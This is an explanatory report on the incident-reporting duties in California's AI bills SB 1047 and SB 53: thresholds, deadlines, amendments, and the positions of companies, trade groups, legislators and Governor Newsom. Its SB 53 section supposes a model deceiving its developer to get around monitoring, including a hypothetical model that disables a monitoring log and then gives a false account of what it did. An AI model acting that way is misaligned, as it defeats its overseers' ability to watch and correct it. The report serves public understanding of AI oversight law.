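# Who supported and opposed incident reporting in California's SB 1047 and SB 53

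## What SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours

California's legislature has passed two bills requiring the companies that build the most powerful AI models to report serious safety incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, Senate Bill 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both. Most of the companies and groups that took sides did so on a whole bill rather than on its reporting requirement.

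Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024; the original text is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Three advocacy groups helped bring the bill forward as co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, described the aim as protecting the public from AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, from AI-assisted chemical, nuclear and biological weapons, and from "automated crime".

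The enrolled (final) text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have applied to "covered models", meaning models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million in computing power. A company would also have counted as a developer if it further trained an existing covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power that would bring them under the bill.

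A state would want reports because the developer is usually the first to know about an incident, and often the only one. The same committee staff opened their analysis with a public letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who complained that the companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risk. Under the February draft, a new office would publish the reports with the names removed and use them to issue guidance on which kinds of AI incident were likely to amount to a state of emergency, in which the governor has special powers.

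Organisations usually register a position on a California bill by writing to the committee that is about to hear it. The AI developer Anthropic (2024) addressed its letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and put "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" in the subject line. Committee staff then list the names at the end of their analysis. The June list has four headings: support, support if amended, opposition, and oppose unless amended. An organisation under either conditional heading can change its position once it sees the amendments. All four positions apply to the bill as a whole. The Flasher Barricade Association, for instance, appears under opposition with no reason given, so the list doesn't show what it thought of a 72-hour deadline.

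### The duty in the final text

The enrolled text of SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. The duty covered incidents affecting the model and any copies or modified versions that the developer controlled. On the natural reading, a company that had published its model for anyone to download would not have had to report incidents affecting copies it did not control.

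The 72 hours would have started when a developer learned of the incident or learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The second trigger matters more, because without it a company could investigate for a month and truthfully say that it did not yet know. The sentence setting the deadline doesn't list what a report must contain or require a follow-up, and it leaves open whether a junior engineer's knowledge counts as the company's or only an executive's does.

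Four kinds of event could make an incident:

1. The model autonomously behaves in a way that no user requested.
2. Someone steals, misappropriates, maliciously uses, accidentally releases or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights "escape". (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Whoever holds them can run the model.)
3. Technical or administrative controls fail critically, including the controls on who can modify the model.
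4. Someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Developers would have had to report an event on this list to the Attorney General only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Without that condition, the first item, autonomous behavior that no user requested, would have been unworkably broad, covering even an AI agent that deletes the wrong folder.

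That condition is about risk, so the harm itself need not have happened. The text sets no minimum size for the increase and doesn't define "demonstrably", though the word ordinarily means that someone could point to evidence, such as a test result, rather than to a general unease about AI. This fits a little awkwardly with the reasonable-belief trigger, which could start the clock without proof. No court had to settle the question because the bill was vetoed, but the most likely reading is that a developer needed reasonable grounds for thinking both that the event had happened and that evidence showed it raised the risk.

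"Critical harm" was the bill's term for the disasters it aimed to prevent. The definition covered:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model conducts, or for which it gives precise instructions, causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
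- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill's definition of "critical harm" excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms that the developer's own work had not caused or materially enabled. The bill did not say how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". The $500 million threshold applied to damage from the feared disaster, regardless of what the incident itself cost.

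In a hypothetical case, a company has spent $150 million on computing power to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and has not released it. The company's own tests have found that the model gives real help with making a biological weapon once someone removes its safeguards. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, a security engineer notices that a contractor's account moved several terabytes out of the network overnight. The transfer could be a badly configured backup, so it probably does not yet support a reasonable belief that a safety incident has occurred. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the team identifies the files as the model's complete weights and finds that they went to a server nobody at the company recognises.

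The 72 hours start at that point, because the company now has facts that support a reasonable belief in a theft, and its own test results show why this theft makes a mass-casualty attack more likely. The report is due by 3 p.m. on Friday, even though nobody has fallen ill and perhaps nobody ever will. The company may not know who took the weights, but finding out the following week would not extend the deadline.

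The duty to report stolen weights would have been less clear if the files were encrypted and the key never left the building, or if the company's tests had found the model no more useful to a weapon-maker than a search engine. In either case, the company could have argued that the theft had not demonstrably increased the risk. SB 53, passed later, requires a report of stolen weights only if death or bodily injury results, and gives the developer 15 days to file it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

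If the company didn't report the theft, the Attorney General could sue, as for any breach, but could win a fine against a developer for a missed report only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for any later one, or $15 million and then $45 million in this example. Because the failure to report came after the theft and did not cause it, the Attorney General would probably have had to argue that the silence itself amounted to an imminent threat. That argument looks decent while the stolen weights are outside the company's control. It looks weak for a late report about a near miss that caused no harm, and the realistic remedy in that case would have been a court order.

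Other provisions of the bill would have backed up the reporting duty. A yearly outside audit would have covered it, and a senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance to the Attorney General. The bill would also have protected employees who went to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that their employer was breaking these rules. An engineer who knew that the company had not reported a theft could have reported it herself.

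### How the duty changed between drafts

The bill Wiener introduced in February already included the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief trigger. The record does not show who proposed the number. That version would have required developers to report "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", and no later than 72 hours. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) still described the duty in roughly those terms. By June the wording about speed had been removed, so a developer could have taken the full 72 hours.

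Under the bill's February version, developers would have reported to the Frontier Model Division, a new office inside the state's Department of Technology. The Division would have prescribed how developers reported, published the anonymised reports, and written the emergency guidance. Its other duties would have included safety standards, accreditation of outside certifiers, and advice to the Attorney General on possible violations.

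The definition of a reportable incident changed more than the deadline did. The February text had no general condition about risk. It covered any theft of a covered model's weights, and autonomous behaviour if it was a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". The version that the California Legislature printed on 8 April exempted from the theft clause any model with a "positive safety determination", the developer's own certified finding that it could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities. By the 5 June version, this self-certification was called the "limited duty exemption", and the theft of an exempt model's weights was still not reportable.

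The Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, amended the bill at its hearing on 18 June. The amendments abolished the exemption, which brought every covered model back within the theft clause, and made an incident reportable only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A developer could no longer certify in advance that the theft of a model's weights need not be reported, and would instead have to judge the risk of each event. Staff explained at length that the exemption had to go because developers were supposed to claim it before the model existed. They presented the wider rewording around critical harm as a simplification and gave no separate reason for adding the new test to the incident definition.

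The Attorney General became the recipient of incident reports in August, when Wiener accepted amendments as the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reported the switch to the Attorney General and called the loss of the new agency, the Division, the biggest change. Nathan Calvin, writing for one of the co-sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, attributed the Division's removal to stakeholders "who worried about excessive institutional overhead". Anthropic had objected to the Division's prescriptive guidance as too inflexible for so young a technology, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

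The change of recipient looks like a side effect of abolishing the office that would have received incident reports, since none of this amounts to a request to send them to a prosecutor. As a result, the enrolled text no longer includes the emergency guidance and has no provision for publishing incident reports in any form. Safety protocols and audit reports sent to the Attorney General are expressly exempt from California's public-records law, but incident reports are not, so whether an outsider could have obtained one would have depended on the law's general exemptions.

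The August amendments also changed when the Attorney General could seek fines and injunctions. The February text allowed fines for any violation, but injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The amended text limited fines to cases of harm or an imminent threat and put injunctions under California's ordinary rules, which by Calvin's account still require a threat of irreparable injury. The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline. In its August letter, Anthropic (2024) listed "overly short notice periods for incident reporting" among the concerns that the amendments had not addressed.

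Reporting was a small part of SB 1047, and the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* covers it in one line. Developers would also have had to build in the ability to shut a model down, write and publish a safety protocol, hire outside auditors every year, and not release any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would have faced lawsuits if they failed. Most of the dispute in 2024 was over those duties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, thought the main thing the bill added to existing law was transparency, but in the June analysis the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the shutdown rule, the exemption and liability for other people's misuse.

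## Who supported and opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and why Newsom vetoed it

### Anthropic's request for 15 days

Anthropic asked for the 72-hour deadline to be extended to 15 days. The request was the last in a list of "minor changes" in its July letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The only reason it gave, citing its experience of releasing models, was that such a short deadline was more likely to distract the people responding to an incident than to help. It gave no example and didn't propose a faster track for emergencies.

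The worry is reasonable, though a first report could have been a few lines long, since SB 1047 did not specify what a report had to contain. The harder job would have been deciding, while still trying to contain an event, whether it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. But 15 days is a long time for some of the events on the list. After discovering that someone had stolen its model's weights, the company in the earlier example could have waited that long to tell the state. The legislature put the same 15-day deadline into SB 53 the following year (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), although the match doesn't prove that the number came from Anthropic.

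Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a company over poor precautions before anyone had been hurt. It wanted companies to write and publish their own safety plans, and the quality of a company's plan to count for or against it in court if a catastrophe followed. Some of these larger requests would have indirectly weakened the duty to report incidents. Anthropic wanted the state to act before any harm only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, made false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That list didn't include failing to report an incident, so the state could probably have done little about most missed reports. Anthropic also asked the legislature to delete the catch-all at the end of the definition of critical harm, which would have made slightly fewer incidents reportable.

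On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. Wiener had dropped the Frontier Model Division and limited enforcement before harm occurred. The final $10 million threshold for fine-tuning someone else's model was also close to Anthropic's proposal. The bill kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a rule making cloud providers identify their largest customers, and whistleblower protections that Anthropic thought too broad.

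Anthropic nonetheless judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Amodei listed three main benefits: safety plans that companies had to be honest about, clearer liability, and more research on reducing risk. Incident reporting was not one of them. He expected the remaining provisions, including the deadline, to be manageable if the state applied them judiciously. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) counted Anthropic as a cautious supporter, which seems fair, although Amodei never asked Newsom to sign.

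### OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz

OpenAI opposed the bill outright. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener the same day Amodei wrote to Newsom. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the rules affect national security and competition with China. Kwon cited the bill's safety protocols, the Attorney General's enforcement role and a new state Board of Frontier Models as examples of California taking on national-security work. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state.

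Kwon did not mention incident reporting, the 72-hour deadline or the definition of an incident. He wrote that federal agencies had the resources and knowledge to manage AI crises, so perhaps OpenAI would have preferred to report a stolen model to the federal government rather than to California. But he proposed no federal reporting duty, and he described a role for states only in matters such as bias in hiring, deepfakes and data centres.

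Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon named several provisions but disputed only which government should be in charge of them. Wiener called the warning about departures from California a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported, because the bill would have applied to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based.

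Like OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) opposed the bill. Axios listed Meta and Google among the opponents who feared it would harm innovation. Transformer's *Wiener*, a report on the senator's town hall, noted opposition from partners at a16z and from the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back. Neither outlet reported what Meta or a16z thought of incident reporting.

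Critics' objections about open models, liability and startups are parts of one argument, which Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made in a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that developers will stop publishing their models if the law holds them liable for what others do with those models, and that smaller companies rely on published models because they cannot afford to build their own. She also thought that nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off.

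In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi responded on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors. He pointed out that responsibility would pass to anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining an open model, and that the shutdown rule covered only models within the original developer's control.

That answer doesn't cover cheap modifications. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noted in June that OpenAI's models start behaving differently after further training on roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). According to a leaked figure, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens. Someone could therefore remove a model's safeguards for far less than $10 million, and the original developer might still have been held responsible for the result. The open-model argument is much weaker against the reporting duty, because a developer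 would have had to report only incidents affecting the copies it controlled.

### The trade associations

In a March 2024 coalition letter, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) called SB 1047's incident-reporting requirements "unreasonable" and said that they were vague and would deter open-source development. CalChamber repeated the complaint on its website after the bill passed the Senate Judiciary Committee.

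CalChamber had a decent case in March, when the draft still covered the theft of even a harmless model's weights. In June, the Assembly's privacy committee added a condition about risk that partly addressed the complaint, although some of the wording remained vague.

The passages from CalChamber that committee staff quoted in June do not mention reporting. In late August, CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill, so a longer reporting deadline would presumably not have changed its vote recommendation. After the veto, CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* listed liability first among the group's major concerns about the bill.

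The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, thought the reporting duty was unfair to startups. It argued that the bill was harder on companies training their own models than on companies adapting existing ones, which it said was the approach large firms favoured. Its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* gave incident reporting as an example, since developers of "non-derivative" models had to report "any safety incident". After June, the bill did not require developers to report every safety incident. A startup would also have owed the state a report only if it had spent more than $100 million on computing power for a single model, which very few startups can afford.

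Other industry letters attacked the bill's whole approach:

- A coalition letter of 8 May, which SIIA (2024), the Software and Information Industry Association, published, said that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. It singled out the requirement, which the legislature later removed, for developers to certify a model's safety before training it.
- A joint letter that NetChoice (2024) published in August complained that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.
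- TechNet appears under opposition in the committee's June list, which gives no reason for its position.

Supporters responded to the general complaint that the bill was burdensome, but not to the specific complaint about reporting. Committee staff called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only above the $100 million threshold and partly because developers already claimed to assess their models' risks in much the same way. They did not separately defend the 72-hour deadline.

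### The members of Congress

On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* described this as a rare move into state politics. The eight were Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Luis Correa. Fortune reported that they objected to the obligations the bill would put on companies that make and use AI. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi then also opposed the bill, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

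In her own letter a week earlier, Lofgren had opposed the bill for two main reasons besides open models. She thought that the science of testing AI systems was too immature to support legal duties, and that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes when discrimination and misinformation were already doing harm. She did not mention incident reporting, but she did support the whistleblower protections. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged members of the delegation to pass such protections in Congress (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

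A third letter, which Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas on 19 August, followed the last major amendments. They still opposed the bill but praised "the public reporting requirements added to the bill" as a gain for transparency, which at first looks like an endorsement of incident reporting.

They probably meant the duty to publish safety protocols, which Anthropic had requested in July. Incident reporting had been in the bill since February, so it was not a recent addition, and the August amendments had removed the office that would have published incident reports. The remark shows that two prominent opponents liked disclosure in general, but it is weak evidence that they wanted companies to report incidents to the Attorney General within three days.

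Gandhi opened his reply to the House Democrats by questioning their standing to complain. He wrote that Congress had passed almost no technology legislation and could override California by passing its own law. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Newsom, it cited the Democrats' criticism in Lofgren's letter and a statement by Khanna.

### What supporters said reporting would achieve

The sponsors said very little about incident reporting. In the June analysis, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that California needed a governance framework to protect its citizens, and that the bill would help academics and startups compete. Encode Justice described safeguards for models more powerful than any then on the market. Economic Security California Action, the third sponsor, blamed the veto on the "deep pocketed tech industry" in a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office released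 with the other two sponsors' statements. In these statements, none of the sponsors explained what the state would do with an incident report. Gandhi's much longer reply to Congress covers testing, open models, the California economy and opinion polls, and doesn't mention reporting either.

In a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", employees of AI companies complained that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share information. They asked companies to adopt principles of openness. Committee staff connected the letter to SB 1047, which they said would strengthen those obligations. That is a fair argument for a reporting duty, but it isn't evidence that the employees had a view on the one in SB 1047.

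The wider list of supporters in June included the California council of the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research. Two digital-rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, registered as "support if amended". The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill, and Hinton said that the risks called for legislation "with real teeth". The sponsors neglected incident reporting, probably because opponents were mostly attacking liability, the shutdown rule and the effect on open models, and the sponsors spent their effort defending the bill on those points.

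### Newsom's veto

The bill passed its final Senate vote 29–9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) made two main criticisms of the bill's scope. First, he argued that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". Second, he argued that the bill ignored how people used a model. He objected that it applied "stringent standards" to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

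Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible if Newsom wanted a law that sorted AI systems by actual risk, although he didn't say how such a law would measure that risk. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi objected that the safeguards in question mostly consisted of having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

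Newsom also wanted more evidence. He would not accept a solution that lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and he pointed to work under way at the US AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies. He and Lofgren, writing seven weeks apart, used the same phrase, saying they wanted to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The phrase is ordinary enough for this to be a coincidence, but it suggests that the congressional letters reached him. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, Lofgren welcomed the veto and again called for a framework based on "empirical data".

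Newsom agreed with Wiener on the need to act. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe and that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. He called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors.

Newsom's veto message doesn't mention incident reporting, the 72-hour deadline or the Attorney General. This doesn't show he accepted the reporting duty, because the message also doesn't mention outside audits, whistleblower protections or the shutdown rule. He couldn't have approved only the reporting duty, because a California governor can strike individual items only from spending bills.

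Newsom's stated reasons apply to the reporting duty to different degrees. His criticism about size applies directly, because the developer of a small model built specially for biology would not have had to report its theft under SB 1047, however dangerous the model was. His criticism about basic functions hardly applies, since the developer of a large model used to summarise emails would have had to report only incidents that raised the risk of a critical harm. His demand for evidence could count in the duty's favour, because incident reports are one of the few ways a state can learn what is going wrong inside AI companies, though Newsom didn't draw that conclusion himself.

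There is little other evidence of Newsom's view of incident reporting in 2024. Wiener said after the veto that he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill, which suggests that Newsom's office had not asked him for a longer reporting deadline or a narrower definition of an incident. When Newsom announced the veto, he said he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts, and the working group he then convened addressed incident reporting.

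## How SB 53 rewrote the reporting duty in 2025, and who took which side

### The Working Group's case for reporting

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li led it with Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. On 17 June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which has a section on "adverse event reporting". The term comes from medicine. A US federal database, for example, collects reports of bad reactions after vaccination, and similar systems exist for aircraft incidents and cyberattacks.

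The Working Group mainly argued that officials cannot predict every way a new technology will go wrong, so they need a way to learn of failures when they happen. It also thought reporting was less of a burden than other rules, since a company has to report only after an incident. It wanted developers to be required to report and users to be allowed to. Including users makes sense because a developer may never hear about harm that happens inside a customer's product.

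The Working Group acknowledged that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as some evidence on vaccine reactions suggests, and that somebody has to read the reports. Running the federal scheme for reporting cyber incidents is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, although the Working Group thought the benefits probably far exceeded the cost.

It advised starting with "a tightly defined set of harms", because broad criteria in other fields had sometimes buried useful reports under useless ones. Officials would then review the reports and widen the criteria if necessary. The section on adverse events doesn't propose a deadline, so it supports neither SB 1047's 72 hours nor the 15 days Wiener chose next.

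### What changed between July and September

The Senate had already passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), but the bill at that point dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, so the unanimous vote is not evidence of support for incident reporting. Wiener added the reporting duty in amendments dated 8 July. He announced them the next day in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presenting them as a way to put the Working Group's recommendations into law.

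The July and September versions of SB 53 both gave developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which both defined as an incident that met any one of four tests. The table compares the July text, as staff set it out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), with the 5 September text, which became law.

| Event | 8 July text | 5 September text |
|---|---|---|
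| Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Reportable | Reportable, but with a different definition of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
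| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always reportable | Reportable only if the manner of it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The change to the first test matters most. In the earlier example, where someone stole a model that could help make a biological weapon, the July text would have given the company 15 days to tell the state. Under the September text, the company does not have to report the theft until someone is hurt, when the report can do little to prevent the attack.

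The definition behind the second test became broader in one way and narrower in another, though the test itself looks almost unchanged. The threshold fell from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50, while the alternative of over $1 billion in damage stayed. The July definition included a model that assists in a cyberattack, but the September one covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If human hackers directed a model step by step and did $2 billion of damage, the developer would probably have had to report it under the July text but not under the final one.

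Deception by a model is now the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone has been harmed. Suppose a model doing routine programming work switches off a log that its developer uses to monitor it, then gives a false account of what it did. The July text would have required the developer to report this. The September text requires a report only if the behaviour also demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a developer could reasonably conclude that one disabled log does not.

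When the Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill on 16 July, Wiener agreed to add a fifth test, which would have required developers to report the first time a model crossed one of the company's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This would have given the state a warning before any incident. The bill no longer included this test by 5 September.

### Who asked for the cuts

The clearest evidence that opposition narrowed the reporting duty is in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September. Staff listed a dozen or so ways in which Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including limiting some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. They didn't name the opponents who had asked for that change. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish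 Line*, also attributed the law's weakening to tech industry lobbying.

In the opposition letters that staff quoted, no group asked that companies have to report stolen weights only after a death or injury. CalChamber and other trade associations came closest in July, when they asked Wiener to "eliminate vague triggers" and called the whole approach to critical safety incidents unworkable for models that other companies modify. The Chamber of Progress complained that companies might face investigation over what a model could enable rather than what it had "demonstrably done". Requiring reports only after harm would address that complaint, but the group was writing about the definition of catastrophic risk and may not have had stolen weights in mind.

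The whistleblower chapter of the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has its own definition of a critical safety incident. Under that definition, access to weights still counts if it leads only to property damage, which looks like a leftover from an intermediate draft. The difference affects which employees the law protects, but not what a company must report.

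The Working Group's advice to start narrow gives the cuts some support. But the group also suggested giving agencies the authority to expand the criteria later, and SB 53 doesn't do that. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. That review doesn't include the definition of an incident, so widening the reporting duty would take a new bill.

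### The duty in the enacted law

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the July text, the reports would have gone to the Attorney General. Staff gave no separate reason for the change, though Cal OES already ran the state's cybersecurity centre, and the Attorney General's department had said it couldn't take on the work without more money.

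The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more afterwards may file an amended report. Members of the public can also report incidents, as the Working Group wanted, but Cal OES has to review only developers' reports.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This probably doesn't solve the stolen-weights problem, because the rule applies only to a "critical safety incident", and a theft that has hurt nobody doesn't meet that definition. In both July and September, staff illustrated the rule with a company that finds its model has helped develop a bioweapon. On a plain reading of the final text, even that might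 not be a critical safety incident until the weapon had done some harm.

SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential by exempting them from California's public-records law. SB 1047 had no such exemption for incident reports. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents each year. Anonymising them may be difficult in a year with only one or two incidents.

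Cal OES may also designate federal rules as a substitute. A federal law, regulation or guidance document qualifies if it is intended to address catastrophic risk and its incident reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's, even if it doesn't require reports to California. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rules declares its intention to Cal OES, after which violating them also violates SB 53.

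SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. That maximum is far less than the $15 million that the company in the earlier example could have faced under SB 1047. But SB 53 doesn't require harm or an imminent threat, as SB 1047 did, so a company is more likely to face a fine for an ordinary late report under SB 53.

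The penalty clause covers only a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no penalty for ignoring it. The whistleblower protections also apply at smaller companies, so an employee whose job involves the risk of such incidents could tell the Attorney General about an unreported incident. The state might then try to use a more general law against the company.

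### New York's 72 hours

New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which gave developers 72 hours to report. The difference from SB 53's 15-day deadline concerned the California committee's staff. In July they asked whether an effective response required prompt reporting, and whether the Attorney General was the right office to handle an imminent threat. Wiener responded by adding the 24-hour rule and kept the 15-day deadline for everything else.

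In September committee staff noted that New York's RAISE Act, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that modeled much of it on SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law kept the 72-hour reporting deadline that California had abandoned.

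### Supporters

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, the first large AI company to do so according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic's letter to the committee lists five requirements of the bill, including to "report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days", and its public endorsement includes the same item. This is much better evidence that the company supported reporting than anything it wrote in 2024.

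Anthropic endorsed a version of the bill that included the 15 days it had asked for a year earlier. The endorsement came after the September cuts, so the letter doesn't show what Anthropic thought of reporting every theft of weights. Anthropic also wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. Its examples were its published safety policy and the documents it releases with new models, neither of which involves telling a government about an incident.

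The bill's three sponsors were Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Unlike the sponsors of SB 1047, they argued specifically for incident reporting. Secure AI Project, writing with a coalition of other groups, pointed out that companies were managing serious risks without having to report serious incidents. The groups thought SB 53 would help the state gather evidence about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and they cited the Working Group's combination of mandatory and voluntary reports.

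In a July letter, the coalition praised the bill for its "tightly defined set" of incidents, which then still included any unauthorised access to weights. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted the letter in September with its references to the Attorney General intact, so the reprint doesn't show that the coalition approved of the later cuts. The sponsors did keep backing the bill, presumably because they preferred a narrow duty to none.

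Dozens of other groups registered support, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute and the University of California.

### The trade associations

CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed SB 53 unless it was amended. In their joint letter before the September hearing, they objected that the bill required a report within 15 days, with no flexibility for an investigation. "Even if 15 days is a reasonable reporting period," they wrote, a company might not know all the facts by then. They also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could impose a penalty.

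In 2024 CalChamber had called the reporting requirements themselves unreasonable. By 2025 it was willing to consider a deadline, and its remaining complaint was about incomplete facts and punishment for paperwork errors.

The bill's terms already addressed the point about facts fairly well. A first report needs only a short, plain statement, and the September text allows amendments to it. The 15-day clock starts only when a developer discovers an incident, whereas under SB 1047 a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred could also start the clock. A company that is still unsure whether an injury resulted from a theft can therefore argue that its 15 days have not begun.

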